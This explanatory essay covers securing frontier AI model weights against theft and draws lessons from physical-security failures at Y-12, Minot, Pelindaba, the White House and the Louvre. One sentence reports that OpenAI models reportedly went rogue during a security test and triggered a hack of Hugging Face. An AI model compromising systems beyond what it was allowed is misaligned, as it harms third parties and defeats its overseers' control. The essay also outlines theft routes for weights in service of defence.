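# Failures of physical security culture and the protection of frontier AI model weights

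## Model weights and how guarded sites protect valuable things

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability of its time, and its weights hold most of what its developer paid for. AI companies protect these files partly with software and partly with physical security, including locked buildings, cameras, alarms and guards. Nuclear plants and weapons stores have relied on the same physical measures for decades. The measures have sometimes failed at these sites, quite often because of what people did or neglected to do. How much an AI company can learn from those failures depends first on what it has to protect, and from whom.

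### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, engineers and an enormous amount of computing, and the weights are the result. For that reason, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), singled them out for protection. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

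Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training starts. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A capable thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

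When a model is stolen, losing control over its use is arguably worse than losing money. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. A thief can retrain a stolen copy until it stops refusing, and nobody monitors how it is used. In a talk entitled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) ranked this loss of control above the loss of intellectual property. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people who want American AI companies to be able to withstand the strongest state attackers. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that gives legitimate developers reasons to be careful.

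Unlike most secrets, weights are also bulky. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. The know-how behind a model is much harder to protect. RAND notes in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an insight can escape in a brief conversation or through a glance at a screen. The comparison with guarded sites is worth trying because weights sit in particular machines in particular rooms, a little like uranium in a vault.

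Most of those machines stand in data centres, specialised buildings full of AI chips, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud provider that rents out computing. RAND distinguished five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and deployment on another organisation's premises. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this would probably become less common. A thief who finds one badly protected copy does not need to defeat the defences around the others.

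### Who might steal them

Bengio and colleagues expect model weights to interest attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states. RAND catalogued 38 ways to gain access to model weights and found that the vast majority had been used in real attacks on other systems. Many take place entirely over a network and end in exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. But the list also includes planting a small device during a visit, breaking in with weapons, and working through people by bribery, extortion, or having a spy apply for a job. The equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

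Several of these routes involve an insider, a person with authorised access to a site, system or secret, such as an employee or contractor. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They disagreed on many points but agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match defences to attackers. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attack a system should withstand, and builds on the measures of the levels below it.

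| Level | What the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals, at moderate effort or without a fixed target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
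| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very top institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

This scale does not cover insider threats until SL3. A company can therefore reach SL2 without any defence designed against its own staff, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

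The definitions also become less certain at the top of the scale. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the level into a working standard for AI data centres, keeps the word "plausibly". RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The upper end of the scale is therefore informed judgement rather than measurement.

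Thiergart's informal guess in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. A year later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) said that the companies face state threats that no company can address alone. Three of its authors work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers, which gives them an interest in saying so, though RAND's interviews also support the point.

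### The public record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. There is no obvious case since then in news coverage up to early December 2026, though thefts may have gone unreported.

The finding covers theft, not leaks. By 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, or two on a looser count, that had leaked irretrievably: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The distinction matters little to anyone worried about misuse, because neither leaked nor stolen files can be recalled.

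Some events of 2026 came close to weight theft but did not involve it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies said six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's answers, which reproduces some of the original's ability without copying its weights. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had triggered a hack of the AI startup Hugging Face during a security test. CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) describes a compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which is a serious breach but not the theft of a frontier model.

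The clean record is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent groups go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of uranium, because a plant can weigh the uranium it has left, while a company whose weights have been copied finds nothing missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its 2021 handbook on physical protection, similarly warns nuclear operators not to take an absence of attacks as proof that their defences deter attackers. Because the AI industry has so few known cases, evidence about how guarding goes wrong has to come from places with a longer history.

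### How a guarded site stops an intruder

The IAEA handbook describes physical protection as a system of people, procedures and equipment that has to detect, delay and respond. By its definitions, detection begins when a sensor, a guard or an access check picks up something suspicious, and is complete only when someone has assessed the cause. Sandia (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, puts this on a slide as "no assessment = no detection". Walls, doors and locks provide delay, which helps the guards only after the first detection, because before that nobody is on the way. Response means that guards reach the intruder and overcome him.

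Everything then turns on a race. Protection works if, at the moment of the first alarm,

time the intruder still needs > time to assess the alarm + time for guards to arrive.

A massive door is therefore worth little if the first working sensor lies behind it.

*Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, describes an invented attack in which five attackers park a truck beside a two-metre fence at night. Four of them cross on a ladder from the truck's roof, so the vibration sensors on the fence will probably miss them. They run 60 metres, blow open the building door and then the storeroom door, load two containers of highly enriched uranium into backpacks and leave the way they came. The raid takes 155 seconds. The first alarm likely to work is on the building door, and once that door gives way the attackers need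 another 100 seconds to finish. The fifteen guards are well trained and well armed, but they need 140 seconds to respond, so they arrive 40 seconds too late.

ORNL then adds cameras, a second alarmed door just inside the first, and restraints over the containers. The raid now takes 240 seconds, with 160 left once the attackers get through the second door. The guards now win, though they are no faster than before, and the whole site's rating goes from "very low" to "very high".

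The guards beat the attackers by only 20 seconds. Their 140 seconds start when the alarm arrives, so they include the time an operator spends deciding whether it is real. If the operator takes an extra half-minute because foxes set off the last dozen alarms, the attackers win.

For each stage of an attack, ORNL considers four probabilities, each of which assumes success at the ones before it: that the site detects the intruder (P_D), that it correctly assesses the alarm (P_A), that guards engage the intruder in time (P_E), and that they neutralise the threat (P_N). The chance of stopping the attack at that stage is the product:

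P(stop) = P_D × P_A × P_E × P_N

If all four are 0.9, the site stops the intruder about 66% of the time. If assessment alone falls to 0.2 because the operator no longer takes alarms seriously, that drops to about 15%, even though every sensor and door still works.

ORNL also teaches a quicker version for experts to work through around a table. The lowest of the four ratings becomes the score for the stage, and the highest stage score becomes the score for the site, since the defenders only have to stop an attack once. This assumes that the stages are independent, but the same operator may be assessing every alarm, and one who disbelieved the first will probably disbelieve the second.

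### Where the chain depends on people

Security culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine whether people in an organisation follow and enforce its security rules. ORNL describes how it affects every stage of protection. Detection depends on staff testing and maintaining the sensors. Assessment depends on whether staff believe the threat is real and are willing to report odd behaviour. Drills and training determine how fast the guards arrive. If the guards have to fight, staffing, morale and even their housing matter.

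Nuisance alarms and broken equipment both weaken this culture. A nuisance alarm is one set off by something harmless, such as an animal, the weather or routine work. ORNL warns in other training slides that a high rate of them makes a wrong assessment more likely. When equipment such as a camera fails, the site needs a compensatory measure, which is a temporary substitute such as a patrol. This is sensible for a day or two, but each substitute replaces a machine with a person's attention. If repairs drag on, the site ends up relying on that attention far more than its designers intended.

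Insiders are even harder to stop, because they are already past the fence. In another ORNL example, a worker slips into an open storeroom during a break, hides uranium under a coat and carries it out past a radiation monitor together with a legitimate sample. The monitor very probably goes off, but ORNL rates the chance of a correct assessment as "very low", presumably because everyone expects the sample to trigger it. The main remedy is two-person control, a rule that no one may carry out a sensitive act without a second authorised person. Together with a gate that needs two badges and a separate team to carry samples, it raises the site's rating from "low" to "very high". But ORNL assumes that the second person is watching and would speak up against a colleague or a boss.

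Three human failures break the chain in different places. Guards may stop paying attention, so nobody notices an intruder or responds in time. Staff may ignore alarms, which leaves detection incomplete however good the sensors are. Staff may also exempt senior people from the rules. The IAEA's guide to insiders, *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats*, lists authority over other employees among the things an insider can use maliciously. A guard who waves the director through skips an access check on the person whose instructions other staff are least likely to question.

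Inattention and ignored alarms came together on a single night in July 2012, at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee.

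## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium plant

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. In 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. The Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities* describes Y-12's main vault, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, as a windowless white blockhouse longer than a football field, with a guard tower on each corner.

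The plant belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the Energy Department, but contractors run it. In 2012 Babcock & Wilcox Y-12 (B&W) managed the site and maintained its cameras and sensors. WSI Oak Ridge employed the guards, under a separate contract.

Most of the public evidence about the break-in comes from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month later, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the record of a September 2012 hearing. Gregory Friedman, the Inspector General, who had spent nearly 40 years at the department, told the committee that Y-12 had been the department's Fort Knox.

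### The night of 28 July

The intruders were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, a 57-year-old house painter. They were protesting against nuclear weapons and carried bolt cutters, hammers, spray paint, a Bible and bread. *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms* (Huotari, 2012) summarises a federal agent's affidavit describing their route. They came over a partly wooded ridge to the north, went past boundary fencing and crossed a road that employees often use before reaching the three fences around the plant's protected area, which have sensors and cameras between them. They cut through all three, setting off numerous alarms and severing some alarm wires.

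The sensors worked, and the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off at the vault. Assessment failed, because nobody found out in time what had set them off. According to the Office of Inspector General, an officer posted inside the vault, right beside the point of entry, checked the area with a camera that swivels and zooms. The rules allowed only fixed cameras for this, partly because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing and avoid it. The camera captured two of the protesters, who were already through the first of the three fences and cutting the second, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or the window, and nobody promptly sent a patrol.

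At the vault, the protesters splashed blood, sprayed slogans on the wall and hammered at the concrete. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. Literary Hub's *What Happens When You Break Into America's Nuclear Bomb Factory*, an extract from a book by the journalist Dan Zak, adds that the three thought they heard people talking in the guard turret above them. They had expected to be under arrest by then.

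*At Oak Ridge* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that Kirk Garland was the first guard to reach the protesters, at about 4:30 a.m. According to the Office of Inspector General, he stayed in his vehicle briefly to take a supervisor's phone call, and noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and fetch things from their backpacks. Garland told Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, that he was alone with them for three to five minutes, that he called for backup and that they did as he told them. He saw no threat, mainly because of their age. A lieutenant locked down the protected area and sent out armoured vehicles and tactical teams, in case there were more intruders, only after a supervisor had arrived and taken control.

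The government has kept the exact timeline classified. Rice told the Center for Public Integrity that cutting the fences took about 15 minutes and that the three then waited about 15 more for a guard. The Arms Control Association's *Security Breached at HEU Facility* reports that more than two hours passed before the arrest, but this probably includes the walk in, which Rice said took a few hours in the dark. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, testified to the House committee that a working system would have brought guards within one or two minutes of the alarms. By Rice's estimate, the guards took closer to half an hour, arriving long after the armed raiders in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's hypothetical example would have left.

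The protesters never got inside the vault, and their hammers only chipped the wall. Poneman said that many more layers stood between the fences and the uranium. But the protesters had reached the wall, and the guards there did not know who they were or what they had brought.

### Alarms and noises with an innocent explanation

Friedman told the House committee that guards dealt with a huge number of false alarms from squirrels and other "critters", and had become somewhat numb to them. The Office of Inspector General's written report is more cautious, citing a senior NNSA security official who thought that false alarms, combined with too many compensatory measures, may have made the guards complacent. No public document records how often guards had skipped a check in the months before the break-in. The officer who silenced an alarm without looking fits this explanation, but experiments are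 a better test of whether false alarms have this effect.

Y-12 may also have had more nuisance alarms than usual that year. It was replacing its alarm system with one called Argus, while keeping many of the old sensors. *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), an audit by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, found that Argus was more sensitive than the old system and increased false and nuisance alarms by nearly 25% when it was introduced. The audit's dates suggest that the changeover began around December 2011. If so, the upgrade had been giving guards more reason to ignore alarms for about seven months before the break-in.

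Guards told the Office of Inspector General that maintenance workers often appeared outside the vault without warning, even at night, which would have made it easy to mistake the hammering for routine work. NNSA doubted the guards' account. The office that supervises the plant's shifts confirmed that roofers, repair crews and others did work early in the morning, but said that the guard company was involved in the approval process. The inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts. The company may have known about such work and not told the guards on duty.

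### Six months without a camera

A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters cut through had been out of order for about six months. A fixed camera was the approved way to check an alarm from a distance, and without one a guard had to go and look or send somebody. The officer in the vault used the swivelling camera instead, and guard officials told the Office of Inspector General that they had thought this was acceptable. Guards also said that nobody told them at the start of a shift which equipment was broken, and that they often found out when they tried to use it.

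Another piece of equipment had a fault that nobody had noticed. The public report does not describe the failed feature, but the inspectors thought it would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the alarmed zone. Security and maintenance staff did not know how long it had been broken. Their tests had checked only that the device was sending a signal, not that all its functions worked.

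The repairs took little time once someone started them. Glenn Podonsky, who ran the department's internal inspections, told the House committee that one camera took 24 hours to fix and that another only needed a tripped circuit breaker reset. Friedman suspected that the breaker was not the whole problem, and the hearing did not resolve the question.

A camera at Y-12 stayed broken for half a year partly because the plant classed cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, classed them as critical. The Energy Department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no time limit. NNSA officials told the Office of Inspector General that similar sites repaired such equipment in less than 24 hours, but the inspectors did not verify this. A senior contractor official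 at Y-12 gave a figure of 5 to 10 days, then conceded that this was a goal rather than a requirement.

Even the slower repair target does not explain a six-month delay. Y-12 also had too few maintenance workers. B&W had them install the new security system while maintaining the old equipment, and it did not hire more people for the extra work, so repairs piled up. The new system brought more nuisance alarms, and installing it took workers away from maintaining the cameras that guards needed to check those alarms.

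While a camera was out, the site relied on a compensatory measure, usually sending an officer to look when an alarm went off. One federal official told the inspectors that cost could prevent a repair, which would make the measure permanent. Yet after NNSA told Y-12 in December 2011 to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard company stopped its nightly interior patrols and reduced the roving ones. NNSA headquarters justified the reductions mainly by the site's changing footprint and by new technology, even though Y-12 was using officers to make up for broken cameras.

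On the night of the break-in, the substitute for the broken cameras failed because nobody went to look in time. Two weeks later, Jill Albaugh, an NNSA contracting officer, went further in a letter to B&W, writing that the site had no proper measures in place to make up for the broken cameras. Huotari reported the letter in *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says* (2012).

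### Officials who thought they could not intervene

The Office of Inspector General found that contractor and federal officials received a daily list of all the degraded equipment. But they had not worked out whether the faults, taken together, left part of the site exposed.

When the inspectors asked federal officials at Y-12 why they had let the backlog grow, the officials cited the Contractor Assurance System, under which the contractor largely assessed its own performance. They believed they could no longer make B&W carry out repairs if it had identified the faults and put compensatory measures in place. One said he had instructions to evaluate only whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not "how" they did their work. At Pantex, by contrast, NNSA still required federal approval for compensatory measures. Thomas D'Agostino, the head of NNSA, told the House committee that he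 did expect his staff to oversee contractors and wanted to know how they had come to believe otherwise.

The split contracts made things worse. One company repaired the cameras, another employed the guards who depended on them, and the guard company could not order a repair.

The quarterly reports that headquarters received on Y-12 drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves and had been positive since at least 2010. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012) says that NNSA rated security at the plant "excellent" and "good" in 2011, although nobody had staged a full mock attack there since 2009. In May 2012, another part of the Energy Department correctly found a high probability that the alarm system would detect intruders, but it assessed only that system.

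Podonsky's office had found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008. He told the House committee that the site addressed them in 2009 but that the improvements then decayed. A classified 2010 report described inoperable cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards, according to a Washington Post story summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012). Friedman found similar problems two years later. D'Agostino testified that NNSA had confirmed that all the findings from the earlier inspection were closed, including those about cameras. He also said that he typically read the executive summaries of such reports but now thought he needed to read every page. If Podonsky is right, the site fixed the problems but did not maintain the fixes, so a closed finding is poor evidence that the equipment still works a year later.

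### How much one inquiry can settle

The Inspector General's report is strong evidence of what happened because the inspectors interviewed guards, alarm operators and managers within weeks and could check much of what they heard against cut fences, camera images and equipment records. The report also shows that a site with a large budget, high ratings and working alarms can still fail to notice three people cutting through its fences with bolt cutters.

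The evidence is weaker on why the guards behaved as they did. Nearly everyone the inspectors interviewed had a job or a contract at stake. Guards pointed to unannounced workmen, federal officials pointed to the rules on oversight, and contractors pointed to the budget. Supervisors had also dispatched the first two responders by mobile phone instead of radio, so there was no complete recording to check their accounts against.

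One break-in also cannot show how much each cause mattered, because all of them were present at once. Nobody knows whether the officer in the vault would have spotted the protesters on a repaired camera after months of false alarms from squirrels. Comparing Y-12 with sites that had similar repair backlogs and no intruders would help, but the inspectors were investigating only one breach. They also knew the outcome, which makes every broken camera look like a warning. Because the protesters were unarmed, the break-in is weak evidence of how the same guards would have responded to an armed attack.

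### Who lost their jobs

Two top contractor officials at the site retired within 12 days of the break-in. Poneman told the House committee that six of the top contract executives responsible for security were out of their posts, along with the leaders of the guard force. By the time of the hearing, NNSA had also reassigned its own chief of nuclear security until its internal reviews were complete. In late September B&W announced that it would end WSI's contract. Another company replaced B&W in July 2014.

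Garland was the only person fired. He told Jacobson that his bosses praised him at first, and that one suggested a commendation, but that the goodwill lasted about two days. WSI dismissed him on 10 August.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had long criticised security at nuclear sites, took up Garland's case in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*. It argued that WSI had punished the one guard who did his job, and that the real failure lay with those who had tolerated broken cameras and ignored alarms. Garland said his employer accused him of turning his back on the protesters, but Rice told POGO that he never took his eyes off them.

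POGO is too generous to Garland. The Office of Inspector General recorded that he did not provide cover when the supervisor told him to, and kept looking away towards other parts of the site. In August 2014, an arbitrator ruled for the guard company and denied Garland's claim for reinstatement and back pay (Schneider, *At Oak Ridge*, 2014). But POGO is surely right on the larger point. Everything the inspectors held against Garland happened after the protesters had reached the vault, so it cannot explain how they got there. And if his bosses did praise him that morning, they can hardly have thought his relaxed approach was unusual.

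### What the repairs achieved

Y-12 repaired the broken cameras within days, although one soon failed again. NNSA put the guards and the equipment under a single contractor, and the site retrained its staff and began adding barriers around the vault. In September 2012 Poneman told the House committee that false and nuisance alarms had fallen greatly. Zak also said there were fewer false alarms in an interview for The Daily Beast's *How 3 Senior Citizens Almost Stole Nukes*, and added that repairs now had deadlines in hours. But in August 2012 a leaked guard test was found in a patrol vehicle.

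The 2015 audit found that the alarm problem was far from solved. The Argus project, which cost more than $50 million, had finished on schedule and within budget and had met every baseline requirement, but those requirements did not include replacing the old sensors and wiring cabinets. From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up on average more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled each month. The auditors gave no comparable figure for the period before the break-in, so this does not contradict Poneman. But operators told the Office of Inspector General that the constant distraction still made their jobs harder.

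The maps in Argus also showed parking lots and other clutter, which slowed responses, and labelled places differently from the old system. By October 2011, before the changeover began, users had listed almost 200 problems with the system, 36 of them critical to how it worked. The project manager put off fixing them until Argus was running, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meetings. Nearly half of the significant problems remained when the auditors did their review. NNSA defended the delay as a trade-off between finishing on time and fixing everything, but the auditors did not think this was reasonable.

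POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that an independent commission looked beyond the equipment and found that weak federal oversight had let security problems build up. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and drawing on several journalists' work, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2015) blamed a fondness for automated security, the use of private contractors and audits that only imitated real ones. The ratings based on self-assessment support his criticism of audits. The evidence on automation is more mixed, because the sensors detected the protesters when people did not, though faith in new technology had helped to justify cutting patrols.

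A review by the site estimated that finishing the job would cost about $300 million, six times what Y-12 had already spent, though NNSA said the true figure was unknown. Site officials told the Office of Inspector General that they would make up for the deficiencies with additional personnel until the money came, and three years after the break-in Y-12 was still using people to compensate for equipment that did not work properly.

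## Official inquiries into other breaches and near misses

Y-12 was a single case, and its problems may have been specific to that plant. Four other failures, at an American air base, a South African nuclear site, the White House and the Louvre, give some idea of whether the same problems occur elsewhere. Five questions apply to each: whether anyone had given a warning, whether detection worked, whether anyone acted on it, whether a workaround had become routine, and who had the authority to fix the problem.

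### Six nuclear missiles that nobody missed

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. Everyone involved thought the missiles were unarmed. It was a near miss, a failure of protection that could have caused serious loss but didn't. The Air Force's full account is classified, so the best public source is the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon.

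The Air Force was removing warheads from cruise missiles at Minot and then flying the missiles to Barksdale on racks of six. Shortly before one flight, staff at Minot replaced one of the two scheduled racks with one whose parts were closer to expiring. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, so the crews collected the rack originally scheduled, which still had its warheads.

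Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside, so the rules required four groups in turn to check what was in them:

1. The breakout crew, which opens the storage building, had to check every weapon inside before anyone did anything else. It did not do this properly.
2. The convoy crew had to check the missiles before towing them away, and did not.
3. The crew chief at the aircraft had to check them before accepting them, and did not.
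4. The aircrew had to check every missile on both racks before taking off, and did not.

The warheads sat on runways at Minot and Barksdale for nearly 36 hours without the guards that nuclear weapons require. Nobody at Minot noticed they were gone. The convoy crew at Barksdale found them by following procedure.

Crews at Minot had been simplifying the work for years. The first check should take about 45 minutes, but the convoy crew had started hitching up the trailer during the check to save time. Minot had once marked disarmed missiles with placards on several sides of the rack and orange cones around it, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper instead. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to sign for bomber weapons by serial number, though it kept this rule for the warheads of land-based missiles. When the Defense Science Board interviewed other crews, some did not think that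 "verify" on their checklists meant physically looking.

Inspectors had missed all of this. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the review, told senators that inspections had become too narrow to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

Reports going back to 1995 had also warned, in general terms, that the armed forces were paying less attention to nuclear weapons and losing expertise. The extracts that the Defense Science Board reprinted deal with headquarters, careers and training, and probably would not have led anyone to watch a crew at work in a storage building. It was also unclear who should have done so. The board found confusion about who could approve moving weapons out of the storage area, and no headquarters above the bomber wing was concentrating on its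 nuclear role.

### Gunmen at Pelindaba

On the night of 7 November 2007, two armed groups attacked the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria, which still holds uranium from South Africa's former nuclear weapons programme. The Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba* puts the stock at almost a quarter of a ton.

CBS News reports that four men got through a 10,000-volt fence, passed the security cameras and reached the emergency control room. Anton Gerber, who ran the emergency centre, fought them while a substitute watch officer called for help, and they shot him in the chest. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), the four men and a second group then fled, taking only a mobile phone that they soon threw away. Macfie (2012) writes in a case study of security culture that the four men were inside for 45 minutes. The attackers in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's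 hypothetical raid needed less than three minutes.

No official inquiry has publicly explained why nobody stopped the Pelindaba attackers sooner. The head of the state company that manages the site ordered an independent investigation, but South Africa has never released the report or acknowledged that it exists. The few public statements are hard to reconcile. World Nuclear News' *Armed robbery at Pelindaba* (2007), published two days after the attack, reported that the company called it an armed robbery. An IAEA team visited in January 2008 and found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat at any time, according to UN News' *No evidence of risk at trespassed South Africa nuclear plant* (2008), but recommended changes to training and equipment. That same month, a South African official told the Sowetan (2008) that the evidence pointed to negligence by some security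 staff. The company had by then suspended six of them, including the general manager of security.

Pelindaba had also had a warning. The newspaper commentary *A Nuclear Site Is Breached* mentions a break-in two years earlier, after which people believed the site's security had been upgraded. The IAEA team judged that a further upgrade plan, under way since 2006, was an appropriate basis for protecting the site. Both assessments may have been correct about the site's plans but not about its security in practice.

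People still disagree about what the attackers wanted. South Africa told American diplomats that the motive was criminal, while Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* reports on leaked intelligence files that attribute the attack to China. If South Africa is right, the defences look worse, because ordinary burglars should be easier to stop than a foreign intelligence service.

Macfie blames the people at Pelindaba rather than its physical defences. That may be correct, but confirming it would require alarm records. Staff may have ignored alarms from the fence and cameras, as at Y-12, or the equipment may not have detected the men at all, which would require a different fix.

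### The silent alarms at the White House

At 7:19 p.m. on 19 September 2014, Omar Gonzalez climbed the north fence of the White House and reached the front doors in under 30 seconds. The U.S. Secret Service's first statement (2014) said that officers had caught him after he entered. It did not mention that he had knocked an officer backwards and gone as far as the East Room. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Secret Service, reported both details in *2014 White House Fence Jumping Incident* (DHS OIG, 2016).

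Officers detected the breach immediately but failed to alert many of their colleagues. Two officers on the pavement saw Gonzalez start to climb, and one tried to grab him. In the operations centre, another officer saw the alarm panel register the breach and yelled "jumper". But many officers heard nothing on their radios. The operations centre also had an emergency alert, but it was only about as loud as a phone, and nobody heard it above the usual noise of an emergency. An alarm panel at a key post on the north side made no sound, so the response team there moved only when it heard shouting.

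The team's dog handler was on a personal phone call when Gonzalez came over the fence, and by the time he caught up he could not see Gonzalez well enough to release the dog. According to International Business Times' *Secret Service Flaws Like Lack Of Training, Technical Missteps*, a separate departmental review found that the team had relied on the dog and believed that nobody could get through the bushes by the entrance, but Gonzalez ran through them. He passed eight Secret Service staff before an officer and two agents brought him down.

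The officer just inside the front doors was supposed to lock them in an emergency, but did not realise there was one until seeing a colleague outside with a gun drawn. The officer shut the doors and was trying to lock them when Gonzalez pushed through. An alarm box should have warned the officer earlier, but press reports at the time said that someone had muted it because the household staff found it disruptive.

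DHS OIG gives a different account. In September 2013 the Secret Service installed new boxes that could not sound an audible alarm, to limit panic and disruption in the building. Two of its own units, the uniformed officers and the president's bodyguards, had requested this at meetings in November 2012, though many employees believed that outsiders had. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the people under protection overruled their guards. If anything, it is more troubling, because the Secret Service silenced an alarm that its own officers depended on.

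An email in September 2013 had also made the silence hard to question, because it told sergeants that the boxes inside the mansion were meant to be quiet and that nobody should report this as a fault. Yet officers and supervisors told the inspectors that they had not known this, so some had presumably worked near the boxes for a year expecting them to sound an alarm.

Several officers recognised Gonzalez that evening from earlier encounters, but the Secret Service had investigated him and concluded that he posed no threat, and it had no legal reason to keep him off a public pavement. A more useful warning came in 2011, when someone fired at the White House, but DHS OIG's *The Secret Service Did Not Identify Best Practices and Lessons Learned* (2015) found that the agency had not learned from the shooting.

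The inspectors also reported that the force was 96 officers short at the White House and had almost stopped refresher training, but they wrote that this may have contributed only indirectly to the breach. At least 20 officers were directly involved in trying to stop Gonzalez. Half of them were working overtime, but they did not report being overly tired.

Two years later, DHS OIG (2016) found that the Secret Service had taken an expert panel's recommendations seriously and made significant changes. In March 2017, another man climbed into the White House grounds and went undetected for 17 minutes. Within days, the inspector general released a summary crediting the agency with progress. *Secret Service Credited for Progress Just as White House Fence Was Breached* (Government Executive, 2017) noted the coincidence.

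### Thirty seconds at the Louvre

On the morning of 19 October 2025, thieves rode a lift to a balcony on the river side of the Louvre, cut through a glass door and took jewels worth an estimated €88 million from the Apollo Gallery. Culture ministry inspectors investigated for two weeks. Their report is not public, according to Security Management's *Avoidable Security Failures Enabled Louvre Heist*, but they testified under oath in February 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) is the transcript of their testimony.

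The door's alarm went off within two seconds, at 9:34, and those on the display cases went off instantly. The museum rang the local police station at 9:35:33. Staff in the control room could see two men with power cutters on an indoor camera, but a lowered blind hid the way they had come in. An outdoor camera had filmed the whole preparation, including the lift going up, but the control room had too few screens and nobody called up the footage until 9:38. A second outdoor camera nearby was not active.

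As a result, the inspectors said, the police headed for the glass pyramid at the main entrance and passed the thieves on their way out. The Paris police chief apparently told the committee instead that two of four crews went straight to the river. The museum's private guards waited more than two minutes to hear which side the thieves had entered from. Noël Corbin, who led the inquiry, said that 30 more seconds might have been enough to prevent the escape.

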